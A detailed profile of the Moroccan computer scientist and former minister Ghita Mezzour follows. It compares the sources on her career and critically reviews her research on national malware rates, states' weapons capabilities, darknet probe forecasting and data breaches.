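# Ghita Mezzour: From Computing Research at Carnegie Mellon to the Moroccan Government

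## Her career from Lausanne to Rabat, and where the records differ

Ghita Mezzour is a Moroccan computer scientist who served as Morocco's Minister Delegate for Digital Transition and Administrative Reform from 7 October 2021 to 23 October 2024. Before that she studied in Switzerland and the United States, taught at the International University of Rabat (UIR) and founded a data-analysis company. Her early computer security research, done a few years before she took office, examined why computers in some countries encounter or host more attacks than computers elsewhere. Part of her answer was corruption and pirated software.

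Most of the dates in the table below come from EPFL Alumni's *Morocco is a hotbed of young talent* (2023), an interview with a short biography. (EPFL is the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne.) MIT's *Ghita Mezzour*, a participant's page for a 2015 workshop, adds the month of her doctorate and her first rank at UIR. *Ghita Mezzour* (2022), by the journalist Safaa Kasraoui, gives the month Mezzour left the university. Morocco World News (2021) reported her appointment to the government, and UN Global Compact's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni* gives the date her successor took the post.

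| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Master's degree in communication systems, EPFL |
| May 2015 | Doctorate, Carnegie Mellon University, Pittsburgh |
| 2015 | Assistant professor, UIR |
| November 2015 | Rising Stars workshop, MIT |
| 2018 | Founds Data in Seconds (DASEC), a data-analysis company |
| 2019 | Associate professor, UIR |
| December 2020 | Leaves UIR (on Kasraoui's account only) |
| 7 October 2021 | Becomes Minister Delegate |
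| 23 October 2024 | Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni succeeds her |
| July 2026 | Heads the consultancy DecisiveAI |

Mezzour told EPFL Alumni that she went to Lausanne because people she knew had graduated there and encouraged her to apply. She said politics "wasn't necessarily a goal of mine". She described teaching, the company and the ministry as different ways of pursuing one ambition, to use engineering for social and economic development. The interview is weak evidence by itself, because a serving minister talking to her old university's magazine has good reason to make her life sound consistent. But she made a similar argument in 2015, six years before she took office, when she wrote in the summary of her research for MIT that her kind of security research could lead to more effective policies.

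She called that kind of research a socio-technical approach, which means studying computer security through social facts, such as poverty or corruption, as well as technical ones. Malware is software written to harm or take over a computer, such as a virus, a worm or a trojan. Security programs detect it and automatically send reports, known as telemetry, to the company that makes the programs. The number of reports differs widely between countries. A purely technical study would look for the cause in the machines and networks. Mezzour's thesis, which used telemetry from about 10 million computers, also tested statistically which social conditions in a country went along with more attacks. In her summary for MIT, she held that most security research had looked only at the technical side.

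### One doctorate, several names

Her doctorate appears under at least three descriptions. Kasraoui gives the field as electrical and computer engineering, as does *Ms. Ghita Mezzour, Minister Delegate to the Head of Government*, from the state news agency MAP. Morocco World News and a conference speaker's biography from CSEFRS, Morocco's advisory council on education and research, give it as "Computation, Organizations and Society". Mezzour herself calls it a joint degree of the two departments in a biography from around 2017 that accompanies the abstract of a talk, *Global Variation in Attack Encounters and Hosting*.

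Carnegie Mellon filed her thesis, *Assessing the Global Cyber and Biological Threat* (2015), only under Electrical and Computer Engineering. This probably doesn't contradict the records of a joint degree, since a repository that files such degrees under one of their two homes would produce the same entry. MIT's page, which dates from the year of the degree, places her in both the School of Computer Science and the engineering department. The University of Maryland, where she later held a visiting post, uses a fourth wording. *Ghita Mezzour*, a page from its institute for advanced computer studies (UMIACS), lists the doctorate as "Electrical and Computer Engineering and Societal Computing". Societal Computing is the later name of the Computation, Organizations and Society programme in Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science.

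A joint degree accounts for all the versions, and the shorter ones are each half right. Universities and workshops usually print the biography they are sent, so the pages at MIT and Maryland may both come from Mezzour herself, and only the registrar at Carnegie Mellon could confirm the joint degree independently. There is no strong reason to doubt it, and it fits her work, which drew on one department that covered computers and another that covered the societies using them.

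Carnegie Mellon dates her thesis April 2015, while Mezzour and MIT date her degree May 2015. Both dates can be correct, since a thesis normally comes before the degree.

### What MIT selected her for

Several profiles mention that MIT named Mezzour a "rising star" in 2015. This refers to a workshop called Rising Stars, not a prize or degree. Purdue University's *Student Aida Ebrahimi selected as Rising Star in EECS* (2015) reports that MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science hosted that year's workshop on 9 and 10 November. About 60 women from the United States and Europe, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers interested in academic careers, attended for scientific exchange and informal sessions. Columbia Engineering's *2015 MIT Rising Stars Workshop Features Three Columbia Engineers* adds that the programme was annual and aimed at people early in their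 academic careers.

Selection carried some prestige. Purdue and Columbia both announced it with some pride when their own researchers got in, and both wrote of the "top" 60 women in the field. The selectors were judging promise at the very start of a career. Mezzour received no qualification from the workshop and gained no lasting tie to MIT.

The description of Mezzour's selection became grander as others repeated it. Her own biography states simply that the department selected her in November 2015. That date is slightly loose, since the workshop met in November but Purdue was announcing its student's place in July. CSEFRS changed the phrase to "Star Rising". The version furthest from the original is in the *Profile* published after her appointment by the Party of Authenticity and Modernity (PAM), one of the parties in the governing coalition. It describes her as "crowned by her surname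 of 'Rising star'". "Surname" is presumably a slip for the French *surnom*, a nickname, and "crowned" makes a two-day workshop sound like an honorary title. PAM also merged the two names of her doctorate into one odd phrase and called her "editor collaborator" of a journal where she was an associate editor.

### Posts in Rabat, Maryland and Washington

At UIR Mezzour was also deputy director of TICLab, the university's information and communication technology laboratory. The sources differ on when she left. Kasraoui writes that she worked at UIR until December 2020, first as an assistant professor and then as an associate professor, and that she ran DASEC until she entered the government. Morocco World News, in its report of her appointment in October 2021, described her as a current associate professor and deputy director of the laboratory, and PAM's profile also describes her as still teaching.

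The two sources that agree may well be repeating an older text, so they don't necessarily outweigh the third. Morocco World News describes her research project on graduates and the labour market in almost the same words as her CSEFRS conference biography, which must date from her time at the laboratory. Both also give her a "B.A" in communication systems, which is an odd name for a Swiss engineering degree. A reporter introducing a new minister on a short deadline would probably use whatever biography was online. Kasraoui, writing for the same outlet a year later, gives a specific month that is not in that biography. December 2020 is therefore the better date, though she is the only source for it.

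Sources differ on Mezzour's title as a visitor at the University of Maryland at College Park. MAP lists her as a former "visiting professor", but the university itself called her a visiting research scientist, and its wording is the one to use. Neither gives dates. The university's institute UMIACS describes her as an assistant professor at UIR, the rank she held from 2015 until her promotion in 2019, so at least part of the visit falls between those years.

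MAP lists her as a former short-term consultant at the World Bank, again without dates. The bank's own speaker page, *Ghita Mezzour*, mentions her work as an academic and an entrepreneur but not the consultancy. The bank hires many short-term consultants and speaker biographies are brief, so the omission hardly disproves the job. The year, country and subject of the work remain unknown.

MAP's profile of Mezzour, last changed on 2 May 2024, describes her as "currently, founder of Data in Seconds". She had been a minister for two and a half years by then, but the description doesn't show that she was running the company while in government. She would still be its founder after leaving it, and according to Kasraoui, she stopped managing it in 2021.

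Profiles like these, written by employers and governments, are usually right about posts and dates, and another source will often expose any errors, but they are close to useless for judging Mezzour's work. The World Bank credits her with "multiple international awards" and names none. EPFL's *Ghita Mezzour*, a page about a lecture she gave there as minister, has the same phrase in a paragraph that matches the bank's almost word for word, so both institutions were evidently printing one text, perhaps from her own office. Policy Center for the New South's *Ghita Mezzour* offers something more solid, that the American aid agency USAID and the military alliance NATO funded her research. The funding shows that somebody thought a proposal worth paying for, but judging whether the results were sound, or whether anyone acted on them, would require evidence from the papers themselves and from the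 people who were supposed to use them.

### The rank of Minister Delegate, and the other Minister Mezzour

A Minister Delegate in Morocco runs a portfolio under another member of the government. Mezzour served under the Head of Government, the Moroccan equivalent of a prime minister, who was Aziz Akhannouch throughout her term. International hosts tended to drop "Delegate" from her title. The World Bank described her as the minister in charge of digital transition and administration reform, which is accurate about her portfolio but omits whom she reported to.

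The rank of minister delegate is still in use. Le Matin's *Qui est Fatima Ezzahra El Mansouri* (2026) reports that King Mohammed VI named El Mansouri Head of Government on 29 September 2026. On 16 October the king made the lawyer Aïcha Guellaa a minister delegate, according to Le360's *Aïcha Guellaa prend les commandes de la Réforme de l’Administration*. Guellaa's title covers the reform of the administration, which was one of the two subjects in Mezzour's title.

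A search of the Moroccan press from 2021 to 2024 for "Minister Mezzour" will also turn up Ryad Mezzour, who became Minister of Industry and Trade on 7 October 2021, the same day Ghita Mezzour took office. Their similar backgrounds make them easy to confuse. Both trained as engineers in Switzerland, he at the federal institute of technology in Zurich and she at the one in Lausanne. Before his appointment, he had been chief of staff at the industry ministry when its title still included the digital economy. A report that "Minister Mezzour" welcomed a foreign technology company could therefore concern either of them, and readers can't safely attribute it to her without a first name or a portfolio.

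### Since October 2024

Mezzour returned to business. In *Ghita Mezzour*, a July 2026 interview for the Moroccan business site Médias24, Fassi Fihri (2026) introduced her as the former minister who now heads DecisiveAI, a consultancy. LNT's *Ghita Mezzour*, an English summary of the interview, calls her the consultancy's founder. No reliable record of her work has turned up for the roughly twenty months between her leaving office and the interview. It is also unclear when she set up DecisiveAI or who its clients are.

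In the interview, she warned companies against hasty layoffs in the name of artificial intelligence and argued that AI does not explain every current wave of job cuts. According to LNT's summary, she also blamed slower growth, restructuring and changing business priorities. She advised Moroccan companies to adopt AI faster and train their staff in it.

Alongside this, LNT cites a Médias24 survey in which 9.5% of companies were considering layoffs in some departments, 28.1% expected to hire less, and 15.9% said that AI had already replaced or transformed some positions. The figures suggest that the first effect workers notice may be fewer job openings. They do little to test her claim about causes, because the survey counts replaced and transformed positions together and LNT does not give the number of companies that replied. Mezzour also now has a stake in the matter, since the consultancy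 DecisiveAI presumably gains when companies take her advice.

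## Doctoral research on cybercrime and on states' weapons capabilities

In her thesis, *Assessing the Global Cyber and Biological Threat*, Mezzour studied why cybercrime varies so much between countries and which governments could build cyber or biological weapons. She had millions of reports of actual attacks to work from, but very little direct evidence about weapons, because governments hide such programmes. She justified studying the two problems together by arguing that both threats cross borders and that either kind of weapon could let a small actor do major damage to a great military power. She also argued that earlier work on cybercrime lacked empirical support and that earlier work on weapons consisted mainly of case studies of a few countries.

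Her main co-authors were Kathleen Carley, a Carnegie Mellon professor who uses computers to study social networks, and L. Richard Carley, from the university's engineering department. The cybercrime research was part of a project that Kathleen Carley led. *Geo-Temporal Characterization of Security Threats*, Kathleen Carley's outline of the project, postulates that the severity of the threat depends on the political environment as well as technology.

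### Why some countries meet more malware

The data came from Symantec, an American antivirus company. Each report gave the malware's name and the machine's identifying number, internet address and country. One piece of malware often circulates in many variants, so counting by name alone is unreliable. Mezzour and the Carleys therefore matched each name to a malware family and type, using a catalogue built from online threat descriptions that they had analysed in a 2014 article. For example, they classified a report of "W32.Aimdes.A@mm" as an encounter with a worm of the Aimdes family.

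Mezzour, Carley and Carley (2015), in *An empirical study of global malware encounters*, counted one encounter for each malware family detected on a machine, however many times it appeared there. They then averaged the counts over all the Symantec computers in a country, including those with no encounters. An encounter isn't necessarily an infection, since the antivirus program may have blocked the malware. The average number of viruses per computer ranged from about 0.03 in the least exposed countries to about 1.8 in the most exposed, with the highest figures in Sub-Saharan Africa. Trojans and worms were also most common there, and many Asian countries had substantial quantities of malware too.

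Experts had offered several explanations for such differences, and the study tested them against one another in a regression, a statistical method that estimates how far each factor goes along with the outcome when the others stay fixed. Mezzour and colleagues presented these results for viruses:

| Factor | Measure | Expected effect | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Bandwidth | More viruses | 0.013 |
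| | GDP per head (logarithm) | More | 0.302 |
| Web browsing | Web visits | More | 0.021 |
| | Top-level domains visited | More | 0.024 |
| Software piracy | Industry piracy index | More | **0.81** |
| Piracy × GDP per head (logarithm) | Product of the two | | **−0.68** |
| Security expertise | Research papers | Fewer | −0.085 |
| | Security institutions | Fewer | 0.056 |
| International relations | Military alliances | Fewer | 0.009 |
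| | Military hostilities | More | 0.054 |
| | Extradition treaties | Fewer | 0.015 |

Only the two coefficients in bold were statistically significant, both at the 0.1% level. All the factors together accounted for 64% of the variation between countries (R-squared of 0.64). The coefficients are in standard deviations, which measure how widely countries spread around the average. In a country of average income, piracy one standard deviation higher is associated with 0.81 standard deviations more viruses.

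The product term makes the effect of piracy depend on income:

effect of piracy = 0.81 − 0.68 × income

Income here is the logarithm of GDP per head, in standard deviations from the mean. The effect of piracy is 0.81 + 0.68 = 1.49 when income is one standard deviation below the mean, and 0.81 − 0.68 = 0.13, close to zero, when it is one standard deviation above. These figures assume that the researchers standardised piracy and income before multiplying them. If they standardised the product instead, the figures would be wrong, but piracy would still matter less as income rose.

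The researchers were surprised that security expertise made no significant difference. But they measured expertise by research papers and national institutions, which are weak evidence of whether ordinary users know how to protect a computer.

A bigger problem with the piracy result is that the effect of piracy may be hard to separate from that of poverty. *Infringing Nations* (Kigerl, 2013) reports that national income is by far the most common predictor of national piracy rates. If most countries with high piracy are also poor, the regression has few rich countries with high piracy or poor countries with low piracy to compare. Something else that accompanies poverty, such as old computers that nobody updates, could account for part of the effect.

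The national averages also vary in quality. The number of Symantec computers per country ranged from about 32 to about 985,000, and one badly kept office network can distort an average over a few dozen machines. Mezzour and colleagues called the work a first-pass analysis. They acknowledged that their data came from a single vendor, missed highly sophisticated attacks, and was already old, dating from 2009 to 2011. A correlation between countries also can't show that the machines with pirated software were the ones that encountered the viruses.

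### Cheaper software as a remedy

Mezzour and the Carleys attributed the African figures to how people there get software. Street merchants sell pirated copies they download from file-sharing networks and dubious websites, where hackers upload infected versions. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it in their regression, and they listed field studies in Africa as future work.

They proposed pricing software by income. They noted that a $119 copy of Microsoft Windows cost 17% of the Central African Republic's GDP per head, which was $700. Governments, they argued, were reluctant to fight piracy for fear of cutting their populations off from the internet, but software companies were losing money to piracy and so had a reason to act. Lower prices in poor countries would bring the companies paying customers and give those customers clean software.

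Some other research supports the emphasis on price. *Macroeconomic analysis of Malware* (2017) cites a study by Osorio, which found that copyright violation depended on access and affordability and that GDP per head and local after-sales support both predicted it. This suggests that a discount might be less effective where nobody sells or supports the software. The discounted software would also have to compete with street copies that cost almost nothing. Enforcement may not work any better. In *Typhoid Mario*, a law article about pirated video games, Moshirnia argues that closing file-sharing sites does little to reduce piracy and increases malware infections.

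### Later evidence on piracy

Later research gives stronger support for a link between piracy and malware among individual users than for the national finding. Advanced Television's *Study* describes research that followed more than 250 users for over a year. Doubling the time a user spent on copyright-infringing sites led to 20% more malware on the user's machine. Following the same people over time avoids some of the problems of comparing countries, because one person's income and habits change less than income and habits differ between countries such as Chad and Norway. However, the research measured time spent on infringing sites, which is different from running pirated software such as Windows.

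In *The Piracy-Malware Nexus in India*, Watters, Gangwar and Mantri put Indian consumers' risk of infection from piracy websites at 59%, not much higher than the 57% for adult-industry advertisements or the 53% for gambling advertisements.

IDC (2015), a market research company, compared national rates of unlicensed software with malware reports from Microsoft, whose data covered 600 million computers a month. Microsoft's data are a useful addition because they come from a second vendor. The piracy rates are less independent, because IDC compiled them for BSA, the software industry's association, which was also the source of the piracy index that Mezzour and the Carleys used. BSA's members have an obvious interest in showing that piracy is dangerous.

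*A Comparison of Systemic and Systematic Risks of Malware Encounters*, by Dambra, Bilge and Balzarotti, is a much larger study that used records from 371 million computers in 2018. It found that a machine's location, and the number and reputation of the companies whose software it ran, helped to predict its risk. This fits the idea that the source of a person's software matters, though a program from a little-known company needn't be pirated. The study also found that heavy use of a consumer's computer greatly raised the odds of encountering malware. The 2015 regression accounted for differences in use only through web browsing, so it would miss heavy use of a shared computer that mostly runs programs from borrowed discs.

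None of this evidence separates the effect of a country's piracy from the effect of its poverty. The piracy finding remains a reasonable hypothesis, with some support from data on individual users.

### Which countries host the attacks

Mezzour and the Carleys found quite a different geographic pattern when they studied other kinds of attack. They used reports from Symantec's intrusion prevention system, which monitors network traffic, and studied both the computers that launched attacks and those that received them. In the 2017 version of this work, Mezzour reported that web attacks and fake applications were most prominent in Western Europe and North America. Exposure rose with a country's wealth and technological sophistication, probably because attackers prefer richer targets.

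This is consistent with the African result, because a virus can spread through copied software without anyone choosing the victim, while a criminal who runs a fake antivirus program wants victims with credit cards. A claim about which countries suffer "the most cybercrime" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which kind of attack the speaker means.

Eastern Europe hosted a disproportionate share of the attacks. An earlier report on the same research, *Global Mapping of Cyber Attacks* (Mezzour, Carley and Carley, 2014), attributed this to good computing infrastructure combined with high corruption. Criminals need both fast, reliable machines and officials who will leave them alone. The lack of such machines may help explain why African computers launched the fewest attacks, a result that surprised the researchers because of the bad reputation of countries such as Nigeria.

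China's absence from the top ten was also surprising and could partly reflect where Symantec had customers. An attack from a Chinese server on a Chinese user who used another company's antivirus program would not appear in these data.

Hosting also refers only to the location of the attacking computer, and the person controlling it may live elsewhere. Carley (2015), in *Geo-Temporal Characterization of Security Threats*, a progress report on the project, warned that others are likely to use countries with high corruption and unsophisticated computer support as the apparent source of their attacks. The study is therefore poor evidence about which nations produce cybercriminals. Rodeheffer (2025), in *Lawless Cyberspace*, still presented Eastern Europe as the world leader in cybercrime, but this is loose support for the study at best, because leading in cybercrime is different from hosting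 the attacking computers.

Carley concluded in a progress report that tougher sanctions on cybercrime in Eastern Europe would probably be ineffective and might make matters worse. A likely reason is that where officials take bribes, a heavier penalty mainly increases the bribe needed to avoid it. The thesis recommended addressing the corruption itself, which is sensible but a far larger task than amending a criminal code.

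The report also stated that international relations had no significant effect on either exposure or hosting. The results therefore supported the project's initial idea about politics for conditions inside countries, such as corruption, but not for alliances and hostilities between them.

### Scoring governments from public data

For the weapons half of the thesis, Mezzour needed a way to assess every country, including those no specialist had studied. She and her co-authors separately assessed each government's motivation, meaning how much it wants a weapon, and its latent ability, meaning how well its existing science and institutions would let it build one.

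To estimate motivation they adapted a model that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen had developed to describe how people in a group influence one another's opinions:

y(t+1) = AWy(t) + (I − A)y(0)

Here, y lists each country's motivation at a given step as a number. W contains the weights that each country gives to itself and every other country, and each country's weights add up to 1. A contains each country's susceptibility to influence, from 0 for a government that ignores everyone to 1 for one that keeps nothing of its starting position. I is the identity matrix, so I − A gives the share of its starting position, y(0), that each country retains at every step.

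Suppose an invented country, Arden, starts with a motivation of 0.2. Its ally Brome has a motivation of 0.9 and a susceptibility of 0, so Brome never changes. Arden's susceptibility is 0.8, and it gives half its weight to itself and half to Brome. After one step Arden's motivation is

0.8 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.48

Repeating the calculation gives 0.59, then 0.64, and Arden eventually settles at about 0.67. It never reaches Brome's 0.9 because each calculation includes some of Arden's original reluctance.

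The researchers applied the model to cyber weapons using public data on international relations and a list of countries whose armed forces had cyber security units. They estimated a country's latent ability from its cyber security research, cyber security institutions and use of information technology. They then combined motivation and ability to grade each country high, medium, low or very low. They published this version in 2018.

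The simple form of the model above makes the debatable assumption that a keen ally can only make a less keen country keener. Real alliances sometimes have the opposite effect, since a government that trusts a powerful ally to defend it has less need for weapons of its own. William Frankenstein, another co-author on the weapons research, studied this problem for nuclear weapons in *Computational Models of Nuclear Proliferation*. Frankenstein used simulations to study friendly and hostile ties separately, and found that a norm against proliferation could emerge from the two networks together.

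The measures of ability are also awkward, because the malware study used research papers and security institutions to measure a country's ability to protect itself, while the weapons study used similar measures for its ability to attack. Both uses are defensible, since people who know how to defend a network often know how to break into one. But a country that invests only in defence would rise in the weapons ranking.

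In a joint study in 2015, Frankenstein, Mezzour and the Carleys scored nuclear, biological and cyber capability together, using each country's scientific, commercial and policy activity. They then applied k-means, an algorithm that sorts cases into a chosen number of groups with similar scores, and described four profiles:

- countries that invest heavily in all three technologies
- countries with nuclear and cyber capability
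- countries with biological capability only
- countries with none of the three

The profiles describe capability, so a country's place in the biological group is not evidence that it has a weapons programme. Much ordinary medical and agricultural science would contribute to the same score. The researchers also warned against comparing a country's risk scores across technologies, because they had calculated the scores by different methods. The number of groups, four, is partly a choice, because k-means returns as many groups as the analyst requests.

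The United States Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, supported both the joint study and the 2018 cyber study. The US Army Research Office and a NATO science programme also funded the cyber study, and the NATO programme funded Mezzour's later forecasting project in Rabat. These sponsors could use a quick way to scan the whole world, which may be why the researchers stressed that non-experts could apply the method with public data.

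### Testing the scores against history

Mezzour wrote in her thesis abstract that she had validated the biological method by comparing its assessments with historical data. She made no such statement about the cyber method. The abstract does not include the comparison's results, such as how many past programmes the method identified or how many countries it wrongly flagged. Mezzour, Frankenstein and colleagues later published the biological method in a journal article, *A Socio-Computational Approach to Predicting Bioweapon Proliferation* (2018).

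Both numbers would matter. If 20 out of 190 countries had once had a programme, a method that classified every country as never having had one would be right 89% of the time but useless, because it would miss all 20.

The historical record is also an unreliable standard. Paxton and Yassif (2024), in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, explain that much of modern bioscience has both peaceful and military uses, and that the treaty banning biological weapons has no monitoring or enforcement system. Outsiders therefore struggle to tell what countries are doing and whether it is legitimate. In most past cases, historians don't know precisely why a government started a programme, so the motivation scores are even harder to check than the final grades.

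Political scientists had raised similar doubts about research on nuclear weapons, which are much better documented. In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, Montgomery and Sagan (2009) listed five serious problems with statistical studies of nuclear proliferation. One is that researchers find it hard to date the start and end of a programme and rarely test whether other plausible dates would change their results. Another is that they tend to leave out prestige and the power of bureaucracies, and to use poor stand-ins for the factors they do include. This second criticism applies quite directly to Mezzour's method, because alliances and hostilities are easier to find in public databases than prestige or bureaucratic power.

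A method that correctly sorted Cold War governments could still fail on today's. The political scientist Jeff Kaplow built statistical models of nuclear proliferation on data from one period and tested them on others, and the results suggest that the causes of proliferation have changed over time.

Cyber weapons are even harder to check, because there is no agreed list of which states have them. Ruohonen (2020), in *Do Cyber Capabilities and Cyber Power Incentivize International Cooperation?*, counted a 2018 paper by Mezzour and colleagues among the few empirical studies that compared countries on cyber security. He also cautioned that nobody can define "cyber power" rigorously and that scoring a whole country is often political. His own analysis used a Harvard index that covered only 29 countries. Mezzour's method covers more countries but relies on cruder facts about each one.

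Later indices also depend on public information. The Belfer Center's *National Cyber Power Index 2022*, also from Harvard, combines capability with intent, much as Mezzour and her co-authors combined ability with motivation, and it too uses only public sources. SecureWorld, a security news site, reported that one such ranking placed Israel well below its usual reputation, which the researchers attributed to much of Israel's cyber power operating covertly. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to find dangerous capabilities, because it is most likely to underrate the governments with the most to hide.

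## Research and business in Rabat: forecasting attacks and studying the job market

At UIR, Mezzour kept the socio-technical approach of her thesis but moved from explaining past attacks to forecasting new ones. She also led a study of why Moroccan graduates struggle to find work, and in 2018 she founded a company, DASEC. Both research projects received foreign government funding and led to published papers. Much less is documented about the company.

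### ThreatPredict

ThreatPredict was a three-year project, funded by NATO's science programme from December 2017, to forecast cyberattacks from both technical and social data. UIR's TICLab worked on it with the French computing institute Inria and with Carnegie Mellon, where Kathleen Carley was again Mezzour's partner. In *Predicting future threats on the Internet*, Jacob (2018) named the US Army Research Lab, Morocco's directorate for information system security and the French company Thales as end users that would comment on the results. The programme of a NATO (2019) workshop lists Mezzour and Jérôme François of Inria for the project.

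The project added social data because a model of past attacks can extend a trend but has no information about next week's election. Mezzour said in Jacob's announcement that attackers often target major sporting and political events. In *ThreatPredict*, an outline of the project, François, Mezzour and colleagues (2018) planned to combine records of attacks with Twitter trends, calendars of major events and GDELT, a large database of events in the news. In *ThreatPredict*, an overview of the results, François, Beck and colleagues (2020) said the aim was to forecast the rate of attacks up to a few days ahead. They noted that an earlier statistical method was reasonably accurate for only a few hours.

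Much of the technical data came from a darknet, which here means a block of internet addresses that no machine uses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact such an address, so anything that arrives is suspicious. Most of it consists of probes, automated attempts to find machines with a weakness. The darknet records them without replying. (It has nothing to do with the dark web, the part of the web that ordinary browsers can't open.)

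Mezzour co-wrote *Exploratory Data Analysis of a Network Telescope Traffic* (Zakroum, Houmz and colleagues, 2018), which analysed three years of traffic to the 4,096 addresses of Inria's darknet. The darknet received about 4.5 billion requests from more than 64 million addresses. Each request carries a port number, which indicates the service the sender is looking for. More than half the requests were for telnet, an old way of controlling a device remotely. Of the 65,535 ports, 550 received 90% of the traffic.

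The researchers then tried to forecast how many probes each of those 550 ports would receive in the next period, which they varied from one hour to one day. The simpler of their two models uses only the port's own past:

x(t) = w₀ + w₁x(t−1) + … + wₚx(t−p) + error

Here, x(t) is the number of probes in period t, and p is the number of earlier periods the model uses. The researchers re-estimated the weights, w, from a moving window of data because the traffic changes over time. The second model adds the past traffic of other ports whose traffic tends to rise and fall with that of the first. The table gives each model's R-squared, the share of the variation in traffic it accounts for.

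| Service | Next hour, own past | Next hour, with other ports | Next day, own past | Next day, with other ports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telnet | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| SSH (secure remote access) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Web (HTTP) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| MySQL database | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

Data from other ports greatly improved the forecasts for web servers and databases but did not improve those for telnet. The nearly perfect telnet scores are less impressive than they look, because the best hourly model used only data from the hour before and so did little more than predict that the next hour would resemble the last. Zakroum and colleagues also picked the settings that gave the highest scores, which probably inflates the results somewhat.

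They acknowledged that the simpler model failed to predict abrupt changes, which defenders most need to know about. They suggested that a large gap between the forecast and the real traffic could itself be a sign of a new threat, but this would detect an attack campaign only after it had begun.

### Tweets about France

Hammouchi, Mezzour and colleagues (2019) tested the project's idea most directly in *Predicting Probing Rate Severity by Leveraging Twitter Sentiments*. According to the project's overview, they found a significant correlation between probing of the darknet and negative feeling towards France on Twitter. They sorted the probing rates into four levels of severity and trained several models to predict the next day's level. The best model was right 81% of the time when negative tweets were included. The overview calls this a 5% improvement over using past probing alone, so the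 accuracy without tweets must have been about 76% or 77%.

Whether 81% is good depends on how often each level occurred. If the four levels were equally common, guessing at random would be right 25% of the time. But the researchers used an algorithm that groups similar rates together, and these groups can differ in size. If three-quarters of the days had fallen into one level, guessing that level every day would be right 75% of the time. The overview doesn't give the share of days at each level, and no other published source for it has turned up. The overview also doesn't compare the model with predicting that tomorrow will be like today, which could be hard to beat when traffic changes slowly.

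The gain from Twitter is easier to interpret because both versions of the model were tested on the same task, but it is small. In a test of 100 days, it would mean about five more correct forecasts, and a few unusual weeks could produce that many.

There is also some reason to doubt the social explanation, because many probes come from programs that scan the whole internet and reach French addresses whatever people on Twitter think of France. Public anger seems more likely to lead to attacks on particular French targets, which a darknet would mostly miss.

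### Illegal markets and data breaches

Two other studies with Mezzour as an author described cybercrime without forecasting it. For the first, the researchers collected 972,655 items from four dark-web markets (Agora, Silk Road 2.0, AlphaBay and Nucleus) between July 2013 and December 2015. They were interested in hacking goods and services, such as malware and ways to exploit flaws that software makers don't yet know about. They found that 20% of sellers controlled 98% of the market and that buyers were generally satisfied. This concentration suggests that arresting a fairly small number of sellers could disrupt much of the trade, at least for a while. Satisfaction is harder to judge from ratings on an illegal market, because sellers have a strong incentive to fake them.

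The second study covered about 9,000 data breaches, mainly in the United States, from 2005 to 2019. Hacking was the most common cause, at 29%, and medical institutions and online services were the most frequent victims. Breaches became much more frequent from 2014, with one every 4 days at medical institutions and one every 7.5 days at online services. The study covered only reported breaches, so stricter reporting could account for part of the rise. The overview also repeats an estimate that the Yahoo breach cost $444 billion, which must be a mistake because that is many times what Yahoo was worth.

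*STRisk* (Hammouchi, Nejjari and colleagues, 2024) describes a predictive system that grew out of the work on breaches. The paper first appeared in a journal in 2023, when Mezzour, one of its authors, was a minister, but its newest data are from March 2021. The researchers studied 795 American organisations with a reported hacking breach and 3,016 without one. They measured each organisation's security from outside, for example by counting open ports and expired security certificates, and collected 2.5 million tweets about the organisations.

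Their main result is an AUC of 98%, compared with 86% using technical data alone. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a random victim a higher risk score than a random non-victim. The 98% figure has two problems.

The researchers reasonably suspected that some of the 3,016 organisations had suffered breaches without reporting them. They combined six models to identify likely victims, and relabelled 347 organisations as breached. To check the method, they hid the labels of some known victims, and the models recovered 82% of them. This check doesn't measure how many organisations with no breach the models would wrongly relabel. The researchers divided the data for training and testing only after the relabelling, so about 30% of the "victims" had that label because similar models had assigned it. The 98% therefore partly measures how closely the tested models agree with the models used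 for relabelling.

The tweets are a bigger problem because they covered the whole period from January 2016 to September 2019, including the time after each breach. One of the paper's example tweets about a victim concerns the sale of 40 million Americans' voting records on the dark web. A model trained on such tweets may be detecting news of a breach rather than the risk of one. Hammouchi and colleagues acknowledged that they had trained the system on data from the whole period and suggested training it purely for forecasting.

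One test used only data from before each breach. The system identified 42.85% of later victims from three months of data and 71.42% from six months. Those figures match three-sevenths and five-sevenths, so the test may have involved as few as seven organisations, though the paper doesn't give the number. Every organisation in the test was a victim, so a system that flagged all of them would have scored 100%.

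### Did it forecast days ahead?

NATO's *Morocco* (2022), a summary of its science projects in the country, reports that ThreatPredict ended in 2020 with a scientific report on prediction models and a working forecasting tool. NATO gives no accuracy figures for the tool and does not mention anyone using it.

Mezzour's published forecasts of attack rates reach at most one day ahead, compared with a few hours for the earlier method and the project's goal of a few days. The project also meant to combine many kinds of data, but François and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most of the analysis still used only one or two sources. The only social data in the forecasts came from Twitter. On this evidence, the project didn't reach its main goal, although an unpublished version of the tool could have done better.

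The overview includes a result from a paper by Evrard, François and Colin, which Mezzour did not co-write. They used 815 million darknet packets to work out which ports attackers tend to scan together, then predicted an attacker's next ports from the first few. The method caught 99.98% of scans in a separate set of traffic, with a false positive rate of 0.0015%. It can help block a scan in progress, but it only works once the attacker has started. In *Monitoring Network Telescopes and Inferring Anomalous Traffic* (2022), Zakroum, François and colleagues, also without Mezzour, later used neural networks to forecast probing. They too looked one hour and one day ahead.

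### What Moroccan employers ask for

Mezzour's other large project, which had a more immediate use for Morocco, studied the mismatch between what graduates learn and what employers want. She led it from February 2017 to January 2020, with Carley as the American partner. The grant's official page is the National Academies' *Data Science for Improved Education and Employability in Morocco*. The US National Academies ran the grant under an agreement with USAID, which confirms the funding source mentioned in one of her profiles. The grant's publication list includes the papers on job advertisements that she wrote with Imane Khaouja, Ibrahim Rahhal and Ismail Kassou.

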